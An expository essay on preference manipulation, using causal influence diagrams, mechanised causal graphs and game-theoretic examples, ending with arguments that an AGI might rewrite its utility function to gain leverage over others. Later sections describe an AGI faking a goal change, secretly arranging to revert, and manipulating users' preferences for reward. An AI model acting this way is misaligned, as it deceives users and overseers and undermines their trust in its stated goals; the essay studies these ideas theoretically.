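# Agents whose preferences affect the world only through their actions, and what this implies for preference manipulation

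## Preferences, actions and causal diagrams

In preference manipulation, one agent changes what another agent wants because the change serves the first agent's own goal. Suppose an assistant's makers score it by how often a user accepts its suggestions. The assistant can raise its score by learning what the user likes and suggesting that, or by getting the user to like whatever is easiest to suggest. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an algorithm that chooses posts for a user so as to get clicks. Its designers want it to fit the posts to the user's interests, but they do not want it to make the user's clicks more predictable by showing polarising content.

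Many formal models of agents assume that an agent's preferences affect the world only through the agent's actions. Whether this means that a powerful agent with its own goals has no reason to change a person's preferences depends on how preferences affect the world, whether events in the world can affect preferences, and whether one agent's goal refers to another agent's preferences. These questions are easy to confuse, and separating them takes a few concepts from decision theory and causal diagrams.

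### Utility functions and policies

A world state is a full description of everything the model covers, such as whether it rained, whether the sprinkler ran and what colour the grass is. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. The number need not measure pleasure or money. A policy is a rule that determines what an agent does in each situation it may observe.

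Since an agent seldom knows for certain how things will turn out, decision theorists compare policies by expected utility, the average of the utilities of the possible world states, each weighted by its probability under the policy. With *w* for a world state, *u* for the utility function and π for the policy:

EU(π) = Σ P(*w* | π) × *u*(*w*), summed over all *w*

The Causal Incentives Working Group, whose members study AI systems with causal models, often uses the example of Mr Jones, who owns a lawn and a sprinkler. In *Causality: A Brief Introduction*, Hammond, Everitt and colleagues work through a version in which it rains with probability 30%, and the grass becomes green if it rains or the sprinkler is on. Suppose green grass is worth 1 to Mr Jones and brown grass 0. His expected utility is 0.3 if he never waters. It is 1 if he checks the sky and waters only when it is dry, and also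 1 if he waters every day, so both of these policies are optimal. Now suppose he minds the water bill, and each watering lowers his utility by 0.1. Watering every day is then worth 0.9 and watering only on dry days 0.93. Only the second policy is now optimal, so this small change in his preferences keeps the sprinkler off on wet days.

### Reading a causal diagram

Hammond and colleagues follow Judea Pearl in explaining causation by intervention. The sprinkler today influences the grass tomorrow because, if someone intervened to turn the sprinkler on, the grass would be different. Making the grass green tomorrow would not affect the sprinkler today.

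A causal diagram represents variables as nodes and influences as arrows, and the arrows never form a loop. An arrow from A to B means that A influences B for at least one fixed setting of the other variables. Each node has a mechanism, which gives the probability of each of the node's values for every combination of values of its parents, the nodes with arrows into it. In Mr Jones's garden, there is an arrow from rain to sprinkler, because he looks at the sky before using the sprinkler, and there are arrows from both rain and sprinkler to grass.

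The diagram matters because observing a variable and intervening on it can give different answers. Suppose Mr Jones waters whenever it is dry and never when it rains. A neighbour who sees the sprinkler off can infer that it is raining, and so that the grass will certainly be green. If the neighbour instead shuts off the water supply, the sprinkler is off whatever the weather, and the probability of green grass is only 30%. This intervention, which Pearl writes as do(sprinkler = off), replaces the sprinkler's mechanism and leaves the others alone. Now suppose that the sprinkler ran on a particular day and the grass was green. We can ask the counterfactual question of whether the grass would have been green if the sprinkler had been off. It would not have been, because a running sprinkler means that the day was dry.

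In *Incentives from a causal perspective*, Everitt, Fox and colleagues explain that information can travel both ways along an arrow in a causal diagram, but influence travels only forward. For example, wet ground is evidence of rain, but wetting the ground doesn't make it rain.

### Putting an agent in the diagram

An influence diagram is a causal diagram with an agent in it. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) divides the nodes into decision nodes, where the agent chooses, utility nodes, whose sum the agent tries to maximize, and chance nodes, which are the rest. Arrows into a decision node show what the agent knows when it chooses. In the garden, rain is a chance node, the sprinkler is a decision node and the greenness of the grass is a utility node. The modeller supplies probabilities for the chance and utility nodes,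 and the agent's policy supplies them for the decision node. The result is an ordinary causal model from which we can compute expected utility. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues add mechanism variables, which are nodes that represent things like the policy.

In a causal diagram, a missing arrow into a decision can show what the system cannot observe when it decides. In an example from the 2019 paper, a system recommends how many calories a user should eat, with the user's fitness as its utility. The best recommendation depends on how active the user is, but no arrow runs from activity to the decision, so the system has to rely on a step count from a fitness tracker. Similarly, an assistant that tries to serve someone's wishes usually cannot observe them and has to work from clicks, ratings or requests.

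The diagram for the post-choosing algorithm has a decision node for the posts, a chance node for the user's opinions after reading the posts, and a utility node for the clicks. One arrow runs directly from posts to clicks, since people click on what already interests them. A second route runs from posts to clicks through the user's opinions. The first route corresponds to serving the user and the second to changing the user, which were the assistant's two options at the outset. The utility node represents the algorithm's own goal, while the user's opinions are a chance node because they are part of the world that the algorithm may be able to change.

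An agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable if it can gain utility by influencing that variable. For diagrams with a single decision, Everitt, Carey and colleagues prove that such an incentive is possible exactly when a directed path runs from the decision through the variable to a utility node. The user's opinions after reading lie on such a path, but the user's earlier opinions do not, because no post can change them, even though the algorithm would gain if it could set them. The diagram's structure shows only whether an incentive is possible; whether a given system has one depends on its probabilities and utilities. The method does not measure the incentive's strength.

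### Changing a preference and changing something else

Someone can often change a person's choice without changing that person's preferences. Suppose a traveller plans to fly to a meeting, and an assistant benefits if the traveller goes by train.

The assistant may give information. For example, it truthfully reports that fog has closed the airport, so the traveller takes the train. The traveller still wants to be on time and has only learned more about how to do that.

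The agent may deceive, for example by reporting fog when the sky is clear. Deception also acts on beliefs. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) report in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* that writers on deception broadly agree that a deceiver intends to cause a belief that the deceiver thinks is false. The deceiver's words may be true, as when a list of real, recent plane crashes keeps someone from flying. In *Alignment of Language Agents*, Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021) leave intention out of their definition because they find it hard to ascribe intentions to existing AI systems. They call a signal deceptive if the receiver's response benefits the sender and would be appropriate if something false were true. Withholding a signal can also count, so Mr Jones could deceive the birds that eat his grass seed. From a distance they can see only whether his sprinkler is on, which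 is more likely when he has just sown. If he leaves it off after sowing, the birds may stay away, even though they like seed as much as ever.

The assistant may coerce the traveller into taking the train by threatening to publish their private letters. Carroll and colleagues adopt Wood's definition, under which coercion leaves a person with only one acceptable choice. The victim's judgement still works properly, and the coercer relies on that.

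The options may also change, as when a railway company puts on a faster train and the traveller books it. If the assistant instead leaves all flights off its list, this comes close to coercion, at least if the traveller has no other way of finding flights.

Preference change differs from all of these. Suppose the assistant fills the traveller's evenings with films about railways for some months, until the traveller enjoys a slow journey for its own sake. On a clear day, with the same fares and the same knowledge of both routes, the traveller now chooses the train. The test for preference change is whether the ranking of outcomes has changed once beliefs and options are restored to what they were. In a formal model, a preference parameter θ specifies the agent's current utility function. The films change θ, whereas a fog report changes only the traveller's beliefs.

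The test is harder to apply in practice than in theory. Cadilhac, Asher and colleagues observe in *Preference Change* that most models of rational action assume that preferences change only when beliefs do. In such models, the traveller who hears about the fog comes to prefer the train only as a means, and the utility function over outcomes does not change. Cadilhac and colleagues argue that this leaves out real cases in which preferences change because an unforeseen possibility comes to light, or without any specifiable change in belief. Carroll and colleagues point to a related problem with the diagrams, which give a person's beliefs and preferences separate nodes even though the boundary between the two may be hard to draw.

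The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) raises the worry that nutrition labels may lead shoppers to choose food by health rather than by taste. One could describe such a shopper as better informed or as now caring more about health, and what they buy doesn't show which description is right.

### Four axes of manipulation

In ordinary speech, "manipulation" covers much more than preference change. The Stanford entry describes a case in which Irving wants Tonya to do one thing when she plans another, and lists ten tactics he could use, including charm, exaggeration, guilt, nagging and making her doubt her own judgement. Philosophers usually distinguish manipulation from both coercion and rational persuasion, but they disagree about what the tactics have in common. Some say that manipulation bypasses reason, some that it is a kind of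 trickery, and some that it is a kind of pressure. Kenton and colleagues count any of the three as manipulation, provided that the person's response benefits the agent. Their examples include a threat to stop talking to the user, which is close to what others would call coercion.

Carroll and colleagues do not offer a definition of their own. They describe four axes on which definitions differ: incentives, intent, covertness and harm.

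In *Reward hacking from a causal perspective*, Ward, Everitt and colleagues say that a system has an incentive for a behaviour if that behaviour increases the reward it receives in training. Their example is a recommender that gets more engagement by altering a user's preferences and mood. Incentives are worth attending to because designers can do something about them. However, a system with an incentive to manipulate may never do so, because of limited data or poor training. A system can also behave manipulatively without an incentive. One with random settings has a tiny chance of behaving as a manipulator would, and a language model may pick up manipulative habits by imitating human text.

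Carroll and colleagues say a system has intent if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. This doesn't imply that the system is conscious. Without a requirement of intent, a system that tried actions at random and happened to manipulate someone once would count as a manipulator. But intent is hard to measure. Carroll and colleagues cite a proposal by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner that counts an action as intended if the agent performed it, could have done otherwise, and had no better action according to its own world model and utility function. Applying this test requires knowing that model and function, which nobody can determine for many AI systems.

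Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably requires it. In their view, a person who knows about the influence is being persuaded if they agree to it and coerced if they don't. The Stanford entry gives good counterexamples in nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips, which are hard to miss but which people still call manipulation. It is also hard to decide whether a machine's influence counts as manipulation. Ward and colleagues mention a definition of manipulation as intentional and covert influence, and a reader objected in a comment on their post that any content can appeal to someone's biases, which makes the classification subjective.

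Harm is what most people worry about, but it is the hardest of the four to judge without relying on disputed values. Changing the default on organ-donor forms greatly increases registrations because people tend to leave the default in place, and many would call that a benefit. Calling an influence harmful also requires saying what the person would have been like without it, and people's tastes change anyway. But if harm is not required and all intentional influence counts as manipulation, then a program that orders mathematics exercises so that students learn more is manipulative, even though it would be useless if it didn't influence them.

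Preference manipulation here requires an incentive, meaning that the change in the other agent's preferences serves the first agent's goal. It also requires intent, but only in the thin sense that the first agent causes the change because it serves that goal. The agent need not plan this consciously, but accidents and side effects don't count. For example, if every good film recommendation also made viewers fonder of long evenings at home, and the recommender gained nothing from that, it would have changed their preferences without manipulating them.

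Manipulation in this sense need not be covert or harmful. The term is wider than everyday usage in some ways and narrower in others. A tutor who openly brings a pupil to love mathematics in order to earn a bonus for exam results manipulates the pupil's preferences, perhaps to the pupil's lasting benefit. A swindler who lies about a share price does not manipulate the victim's preferences, because the victim wants money as much as before.

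## The assumption that preferences work only through actions

Suppose that agent A takes action *a* and agent B takes action *b*. B's preference parameter θ records which utility function B currently has. The world is in state *s* before they act and in state *s′* afterwards. The action-only assumption is then

P(*s′* | *s*, *a*, *b*, θ) = P(*s′* | *s*, *a*, *b*)

For anyone who knows the state and both actions, also knowing what B wants doesn't improve their prediction of the next state. For example, let B be Mr Jones and A the neighbour who can shut off his water. On a dry day with the water on and the sprinkler off, the grass will be brown whether Mr Jones wants a green lawn or no longer cares about it.

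Preferences can still make a large difference under this assumption. If Mr Jones wants green grass and waters on dry days, the grass is always green. If he stops caring and never waters, it is green only when it rains, which is 30% of the time. Suppose both agents choose at the same moment, and π(*b* | *s*, θ) is the probability that B takes action *b* in state *s* when B has preferences θ. The overall effect of B's preferences is then

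P(*s′* | *s*, *a*, θ) = Σ π(*b* | *s*, θ) × P(*s′* | *s*, *a*, *b*), summed over all *b*

On the right-hand side, θ appears only in B's policy.

The assumption is meaningful only if *s* leaves out B's preferences. B presumably stores them somewhere in the world, such as in a brain or a computer's memory. If *s* described that place too, then knowing *s* would mean knowing θ, and the equation would hold for any system.

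We should also read the equation as a causal claim that changing θ while holding the state and the actions fixed doesn't change what happens next. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) discusses a parasite that makes its hosts fond of cats and also has uncomfortable side effects. Someone's fondness for cats is then evidence that they will feel unwell, even if we already know whether they petted one. If a model leaves out the parasite, the equation fails as a statement about evidence. It still holds as a causal claim, because making a healthy person fond of cats would not make them ill.

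### The policy-only version

The equation holds *a* fixed, so it doesn't specify how A came to choose *a*. Suppose Mr Jones would telephone the neighbour if her children cut across his lawn. The children know this and keep off, so he never telephones. If he didn't mind them crossing, they would cross and he still wouldn't telephone. He does the same thing in both cases, but the lawn ends up in a different condition.

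If the children have seen him telephone before, his earlier actions explain why they keep off, and his preferences have still affected the lawn only through his actions. If they worked out in some other way that he would telephone, his preferences have affected the lawn through his policy, including a part of it that he never had to carry out. The full action-only assumption excludes this second case, because it requires A's action, and everything else in the world, to depend on B's preferences only through what B actually does.

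A weaker, policy-only version says that B's preferences make no difference except through B's policy. With π for B's policy, we can write it as

P(*s′* | *s*, *b*, π, θ) = P(*s′* | *s*, *b*, π)

This leaves out *a*, because B's policy may now affect A's action. The policy-only version allows the policy to matter other than through B's action, as long as θ adds nothing once we know the policy.

A hiring game in *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge, 2024), taken from the economist Michael Spence, gives a numerical example of the difference. A worker is either hard-working or lazy and decides whether to go to university. Getting the job raises the worker's payoff by 5, while going to university lowers it by 1 for a hard-working person and 2 for a lazy one. The firm sees only whether the worker went to university. It gains 3 by hiring a hard worker, loses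 2 by hiring a lazy one and loses 1 by rejecting a hard worker.

Suppose a quarter of workers are hard-working and the rest are lazy. If both kinds go to university, hiring a graduate is worth 0.25 × 3 − 0.75 × 2 = −0.75 to the firm and rejecting one is worth −0.25, so the firm rejects graduates. Now suppose going to university would lower a lazy worker's utility by 6. A job worth 5 can't make up for that, so only hard workers go. Hiring a graduate is then worth 3 and rejecting one −1, so the firm hires graduates. A hard-working graduate has done the same thing in both cases but gets the job only in the second. The firm's decision changed because the worker's policy changed, in particular what a lazy worker would have done. In Mishra and colleagues' diagram, the worker's utility affects the firm's decision rule only through the worker's decision rule.

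Even the policy-only version fails if other agents respond to the preferences themselves, as in some cases MacIntosh discusses in *Preference-Revision and the Paradoxes of Instrumental Rationality*.

### Mechanised causal graphs

In an ordinary influence diagram, policies and utility functions are not nodes, so the diagram can't show what would happen if one of them changed. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) addresses this by adding a node for each variable's mechanism. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses a variant of this method to work out from experiments which parts of a system are agents.

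A mechanised causal graph has two kinds of variable. Object-level variables describe what happens on a particular occasion, such as whether the sprinkler is on. Mechanism variables describe how an object-level variable depends on its object-level parents. Each object-level variable has exactly one mechanism variable, with an arrow from the mechanism to the variable. The mechanism of a decision is the agent's decision rule, the part of its policy that covers that decision. Arrows can also run between mechanisms. Unlike arrows between object-level variables, these can form loops, for example when two players each adapt their policy to the other's.

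The paper's main example is a mouse that starts in the middle of three squares and decides whether to go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse reaches the side it chose with probability *p* = 0.75 and otherwise slips to the opposite side. The cheese is on the right with probability *q* = 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The mouse's utility is 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 if it doesn't. At the object level, the decision affects the position, which affects the utility. The three mechanisms are the decision rule, the slipperiness *p* and the cheese distribution *q*. Arrows run from *p* and *q* to the decision rule, because a mouse that knows about a change in either will adapt.

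If the mouse goes right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. If it goes left, the probability is 0.30. Suppose an experimenter changes *q* to 0.1, so that the cheese is usually on the left. The table compares a mouse that adapts with one whose decision rule the experimenter holds fixed.

| Cheese on the right (*q*) | Decision rule | Mouse ends up on the right | Mouse gets the cheese |
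|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | go right | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| 0.1 | go left (adapted) | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| 0.1 | go right (held fixed) | 0.75 | 0.30 |

Changing the utility mechanism can affect the mouse's position only by changing the decision rule, which affects the decision and, through it, the position. The utility mechanism has no arrow to the position or to *p*, and the utility itself has no outgoing arrows, so no other route exists. With the decision rule fixed, the mouse is on the right 75% of the time wherever the cheese is.

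Whether the mouse adapts also depends on when the change happens. Hammond and colleagues distinguish interventions made before agents choose their policies from those made afterwards. If the mouse runs many times and learns only between runs, an intervention on a mechanism applies to every run, while an object-level intervention affects a single run after the learning has settled. If the experimenter takes away the cheese on one such run, the mouse still goes right.

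The mouse's decision rule responds to both *p* and *q*, but the mouse cares about its position only as a means to the cheese. Kenton and colleagues capture this distinction with terminal edges. An edge from the mechanism of a variable W to the mechanism of a variable V is terminal if V's mechanism still responds to W's after an experimenter cuts W off from its children, but stops responding after the experimenter cuts V off from its children.

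The arrow from *q* to the decision rule passes both tests. The utility has no children to cut off, so the mouse keeps responding to *q*, but it would have no reason to respond if its choices no longer affected its position. The arrow from *p* fails because the mouse would stop adapting to the ice if the experimenter handed out cheese at random wherever the mouse stood. Kenton and colleagues classify a variable as a decision if a terminal edge enters its mechanism, and as a utility if one leaves its mechanism. On their account, agents are roughly systems that would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe isn't an agent, because it wouldn't have been larger if the pipe had been wider.

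### Utility functions and payoffs

In the mouse example, the utility mechanism is the location of the cheese. Changing *q* doesn't change the mouse's preference for cheese. To represent a change in that preference, we can give the cheese's location its own node, with *q* as its mechanism, and let the utility mechanism be a parameter θ for whether the mouse likes or dislikes cheese.

With *q* at 0.9, a mouse that dislikes cheese goes left, which avoids the cheese 70% of the time. A cheese-loving mouse moves exactly the same way when *q* is 0.1, so an experimenter who saw only the movements couldn't tell whether the mouse's taste or the cheese had changed. But under the action-only assumption about θ, changing the mouse's taste changes only what the mouse does, whereas moving the cheese changes the world directly.

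We can also put θ at the object level, as Kenton and colleagues do for a game in which a human and a robot share a utility. The human's decisions depend on θ, and the robot observes those decisions but not θ. Because no arrow runs from θ to the robot's decisions, the human's preferences can affect what the robot does only through what the human does.

A utility function is also different from the payoff an agent receives. Suppose Mr Jones minds his water bill, so that watering every day is worth 0.9 to him. If the town starts refunding the cost of the water, watering every day is worth 1 again. His payoff has changed, and his behaviour may change too, but he still likes green grass and dislikes paying for water. A payoff can also have effects of its own, since cheese makes a mouse fatter and Mr Jones can spend his refund. If such effects matter, the modeller should represent the cheese or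 the money as part of the world and keep the utility node for the value the agent places on it.

### Where the assumption appears in standard models

A Markov decision process is the usual model of a single agent that acts repeatedly. It has a transition function P(*s′* | *s*, *a*), which gives the probability of the next state, and a separate reward function, which scores states and actions. Because the transition function doesn't take the reward function as an input, we can change the reward function without changing how the world responds to any action. The action-only assumption is therefore implicit in the definition. Games that unfold over time have the same structure, with transition probabilities P(*s′* | *s*, *a*, *b*) and a separate payoff function for each player. In a one-shot game written as a table, the players' actions select a cell, and their preferences appear only as the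 numbers in it.

When a game is solved for a Nash equilibrium, one player's preferences can also affect another player's policy. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can do better by changing only their own policy. If B's payoffs change, B's policy may change, and A's best response may then change too. The environment still satisfies the action-only assumption, but between the players only the policy-only version has to hold, as in the hiring game.

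We can derive the policy-only version from the way Mishra and colleagues define a causal game, which is an influence diagram with several agents. Given everyone's policies, the joint probability of the chance variables *x*, decisions *d* and utilities *u* is a product:

P(*x*, *d*, *u*) = Π P(*xᵢ* | parents) × Π π(*dⱼ* | parents) × Π P(*uₖ* | parents)

The players' utility functions appear only in the last group of factors. If the utility nodes have no outgoing arrows, that group sums to 1 over all values of *u*. The remaining factors contain only the environment's probabilities and the policies, so once we know the policies, the utility functions make no further difference to what happens. A separate assumption in these models is that arrows between mechanisms run only into decision rules, so nothing changes the utility functions.

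The formula for expected utility, EU(π) = Σ P(*w* | π) × *u*(*w*), reflects the same assumption, because the probability of a world state depends on the policy but not on *u*. If preferences affected the world directly, the formula would need P(*w* | π, *u*), and two agents who followed the same policy could face different odds because they wanted different things.

In the paper with the cat parasite, Everitt and colleagues explicitly state a stronger form of the assumption, which they call dualism. In a dualistic model, an agent can affect its environment only by acting, and nothing in the environment carries any further information about the agent. The second condition excludes cases like that of the children, who respond to a policy that Mr Jones has not acted on. Dualism is stronger than the action-only assumption because it covers everything about the agent, including its beliefs and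 source code, not just its preferences. A computer whose processor warms the room violates dualism, but it doesn't violate the action-only assumption if it produces the same heat whatever its goal is.

Everitt and colleagues think that dualism is accurate for a program that plays chess, Go or a video game, and that this explains why the assumption is so common in AI research. They think it is often false of real agents, which are part of their environment and run on its hardware. Their alternative model adds a hidden state that can influence both the agent's action and what the agent then observes. If that state includes the agent's preferences, those preferences can affect the outcome without going through the action.

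The assumption makes modelling much easier. A modeller can learn once how the world responds to actions, then work out the best policy for any utility function. With 10 states, 3 actions for each of two agents and 50 possible utility functions for B, the modeller needs 90 probability distributions for the next state. Without the assumption, the modeller could need 4,500. The assumption also lets agent A plan around B by predicting B's actions, even if A knows little about B's motives. And if an experiment changes someone's preferences and the world then turns out differently, the modeller knows to look for the explanation in that person's behaviour.

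### Deciding what counts as a mechanism

Someone has to sort the variables in a mechanised causal graph into mechanisms and object-level variables. Ryan Carey, a co-author of *Agent Incentives*, objected to this in a comment on zac_kenton's *Discovering Agents* (2022), the forum post that announced the paper. He accepted that the definition of an agent works once the variables are neatly divided, but he didn't think a physical system comes with such a division. To apply the definition, we have to know what counts as a policy and which of its causes count as representations of how actions influence the world. Carey asked whether a spinal reflex is a policy, and whether an ant's decision to fight comes from a representation of a desire to save its queen. He doubted that such questions have objectively right answers.

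Tom Everitt, another of the paper's authors, replied that repeated games provide a natural division. An appendix by Kenton and colleagues shows how this works for an algorithm that repeatedly picks one of several slot machines, or "arms", and receives a reward. The algorithm's policy in round two depends on the arm it picked and the reward it received in round one, so the reward mechanism in round one influences the later policy through that reward. The modeller then drops the arm and reward of round one from the graph, which leaves a direct arrow from the reward mechanism to the later policy. Merging the mechanisms of the two rounds produces a graph like the mouse's, with a terminal edge from the reward mechanism to the policy.

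This answers part of Carey's objection. He pointed out that an action can't influence the policy that produced it, so an arrow from the effects of actions to the policy needs an explanation. In a repeated game, the explanation is that the agent learned from earlier rounds what its actions do. The mechanisms are whatever stays the same from round to round, and the object-level variables are what happens within a round.

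But someone still has to decide what counts as a round and how long a policy lasts, which isn't always obvious. Suppose a language model with fixed weights reads that the rules of its task have changed and starts to act differently. Its policy hasn't changed if "policy" means the complete mapping from text to output, but it has if "policy" means the way of acting that the model adopts after reading the rules. Whether the model counts as an agent therefore depends on which definition is used. People also change their plans after a single event, and some important decisions occur only once, so there are no earlier rounds to learn from.

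Everitt answered that evolution would have produced another spinal reflex if the human environment had been different, so he traces the reflex to a decision by evolution. Kenton and colleagues treat thermostats similarly. If someone rewired a heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would not adapt, but designers who knew about the rewiring would have built a different thermostat. They conclude that the thermostat alone is not an agent, while the thermostat together with the process that created it is. This is consistent, but it makes agency depend on where the modeller draws the system's boundary. Everitt said he wanted to develop an account of "proper agents", which are agents in themselves and don't merely inherit their agency from evolution, design or training.

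The paper itself acknowledges that the labels depend on the choice of variables. One of its examples has three variables: the blueprint for a thermometer, the finished thermometer and whether its readings are correct. With all three included, the blueprint is a decision and correctness is a utility. The thermometer becomes the decision if the blueprint is left out, and the utility if correctness is left out. In reply to another comment, zac_kenton said he expected that merging variables would not change whether a graph contains any agents, though he had no results to show this and thought the number of agents could change.

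So Everitt's reply works well for a system that learns over many similar rounds, because an experimenter can change something in every round and see whether the policy adapts. But it doesn't show that every physical system has a single correct division. The forum post *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* goes further, treating an agent's preferences as an interpretation that observers adopt for some purpose rather than a fact about the agent. On that view, we can test the action-only assumption only after choosing an interpretation.

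Whether the assumption holds can depend on what we count as an action. Suppose Mr Jones frowns whenever he sees brown grass, and his frown scares the birds away. If frowning is one of his actions, his preferences affect the birds only through his actions, but if the frown is an involuntary symptom of what he wants, the assumption fails. We could make the assumption hold by counting every effect of a preference as an action, but then it would be true by definition and rule nothing out. A modeller therefore has to specify an agent's actions before asking whether its preferences have other effects. This is easy for a chess program, whose actions are its moves, but harder for a person whose face shows what they want.

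## Preferences that others can observe or predict

If a person's face shows what they want, other people can respond before the person does anything. This can make a threat work. Suppose B owns an orchard and C is thinking of stealing apples that are worth 3 to each of them. After a theft, B could report C. Reporting would cause B trouble worth −1 and get C fined 5, and it wouldn't bring back the apples. If B cares only about apples and trouble, reporting turns a loss of 3 into a loss of 4. C knows B won't report, so C steals. Now suppose B would get enjoyment worth 2 from seeing C punished. Reporting leaves B with −3 − 1 + 2 = −2, which is better than −3, so B would report the theft. If C can see this, C stays away, because stealing would leave C with 3 − 5 = −2.

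B does nothing in either case but keeps the apples only in the second, so the action-only assumption fails, as it does when the children work out that Mr Jones would telephone. C doesn't have to be certain that B would report a theft. If *p* is the probability that B would, stealing is worth 3 − 5*p* to C, so any probability above 60% deters it.

Whether the policy-only version also fails depends on what C responds to. If C can tell what B would do after a theft, B's enjoyment makes no further difference, and the apples would be just as safe if B were forgiving but had signed a binding contract to report thieves. But suppose C can see only that B is vindictive and has to guess what B would do, and B has privately sworn never to report anyone. B's policy is then the same as a forgiving person's, but the apples are still safe because C sees the vindictiveness and doesn't know about the oath,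 so B's preferences matter even with the policy held fixed.

### Why an agent might change its own utility function

An agent that could rewrite its own preferences might make itself vindictive on purpose. This conflicts with a common argument that agents protect their utility functions because they judge any change by the utility function they have now. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a March 2008 talk, gives the example of an agent that loves books. If an arsonist gave it the goal of burning books, it would work against what it values now, so it has a reason to prevent the change.

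Omohundro allows three exceptions, all of which arise because an agent stores its utility function physically. In the first, the agent's goal refers to the stored function itself. For example, its utility might be the total future time during which its stored function equals zero, in which case it does best by overwriting the function. In the second, the function takes up so much storage that the agent gains by deleting parts it doesn't expect to use. Omohundro considers both cases unlikely. In the third, which he finds more interesting and credits to Carl Shulman, an agent adds a term to its utility function that values retribution, even when this harms the agent, and then reveals the change to possible attackers.

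The first two exceptions don't require observers. An agent that cares about its stored utility function cares about the part of the world that *s* must exclude for the action-only assumption to mean anything. An agent with a bulky utility function has less memory for everything else, so its preferences affect the world regardless of its actions. Only retribution works through other agents, in the same way as B's vindictiveness.

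*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) develops the third exception into a general argument about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with abilities as broad as a person's. Its premise is that a rational agent should change its utility function if and only if it expects the change to produce better results by its current one. A change normally has a drawback, because the agent's future self will pursue something a little different. In most cases, only better treatment by other agents can make up for this. The agent must therefore care how others treat it, and they must be able to observe its utility function at least in part, since otherwise they wouldn't respond to the change. An agent that meets both conditions may do better by its current utility function if it adopts a different one.

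Miller and colleagues argue that an agent's best behaviour under its current utility function *U* can include changing *U*. They imagine a villain with a gun and a brain scanner who will destroy everything the agent values unless the scanner shows a different utility function. Acting differently while keeping *U* won't satisfy the villain. The example answers a quick argument that an agent can never gain, as measured by *U*, from changing *U*. Let π be the best policy under *U*, and π′ the best policy under a new utility function. If π′ did better than π as measured by *U*, then π wasn't the best policy under *U*, and the agent could follow π′ without changing what it wants. This argument assumes that the probability of a world state depends only on the policy, P(*w* | π), but the villain makes it depend on the utility function too, P(*w* | π, *u*).

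In a more ordinary example, Alice can be nice or mean to an AGI, and the AGI wants to promise her a reward for being nice. Her being nice adds 5 to the AGI's utility, giving the reward subtracts 2, and she will be nice only if she expects the reward. Once she has been nice, the AGI prefers to keep the reward, which leaves it with 5 instead of 3. Alice foresees this and is mean, so the AGI gets 0. If the AGI lets her see it change its utility function to subtract 10 for breaking its word, it will prefer to give the reward. Alice will then be nice, and the AGI will end up with 3 by its old utility function. The same change makes its threats credible, and it never has to carry out a threat that works.

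Sometimes an agent gains from changing its preferences only because of how others respond. Suppose an AGI that wants as many paperclips as possible expects to meet enemies. It visibly changes its utility function so that green paperclips are terrible for it. Enemies who want to hurt it then start making green paperclips, and each one is a gain under the old utility function.

An AGI could reveal such changes by showing observers its code, or several AGIs could let a trusted program read their code and report only their utility functions. Observers can also infer some of what an AGI wants from its choices, and to hide this, the AGI would sometimes have to act against its own interests.

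A reputation for honesty might make the AGI's promises credible without any change in what it wants. Miller and colleagues agree that this reduces the gain from such a change, but think the temptation to cheat may sometimes be too strong for reputation to prevent cheating. They add that reputation is worth less to an agent that can rewrite itself, since it could win back trust after a public betrayal by changing its utility function. Other agents know this, so they rely less on its reputation. They may also become suspicious of an agent that could have made itself honest and didn't.

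Visible honesty can be a disadvantage, though. Suppose the AGI defends a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker who knows that it is strong leaves it alone, one who knows that it is weak destroys it, and one who is unsure only raids the fields. An AGI that can't lie will announce that the castle is strong whenever it is, so the attacker can infer from silence that it is weak. If the AGI loses 10 when the castle is destroyed and 2 when the fields are raided, it loses 5 on average if it is known to be honest and 2 if it is known to be willing to lie. Bargaining has a similar problem. Someone who would hate to get less than $80 of a shared $100 will probably get $80, but two such people will get nothing. These examples limit which preference changes are beneficial, but they don't show that none are.

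A more serious difficulty is that the AGI would gain even more by convincing others that it had changed when it hadn't, or by changing and secretly arranging to change back later. Others will therefore demand evidence that is hard to fake. Once it has really changed, the AGI will also want to find and disable anything its former self set up to change it back. The suspicion and the precautions both reduce what the AGI gains from changing.

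A series of changes that each look good at the time can also leave an agent hating what it originally wanted. Suppose an AGI that wants paperclips allies with one that wants thumbtacks, and both adopt a utility function that weights the two objects equally. A third AGI that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips then threatens war unless both adopt its goals. By their shared utility function, the extra thumbtacks may be worth losing every paperclip, so they agree. The first AGI now hates paperclips. It could have protected itself by ruling out later changes that were losses by its original utility function, but its allies might then have trusted it less, because its original goal would still limit what it agreed to.

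Miller and colleagues argue against a strong form of the orthogonality thesis. The thesis, which Bostrom (2012) sets out in *The Superintelligent Will*, is that an agent of almost any intelligence could have almost any final goal. Miller and colleagues accept that each such combination is possible in some environments, but they deny that it is possible in every environment, since a more intelligent agent would be better at seeing which changes to its goals would benefit it. An AGI far more powerful than everyone around it has no reason to change its goals. Among many closely matched AGIs that compete to survive and don't coordinate, each might have to give up nearly all of its original goals to influence the others. They stress that convergence on a single utility function is only a possibility, as a mixture of aggressive and passive agents could also be stable.

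### Preferences under natural selection

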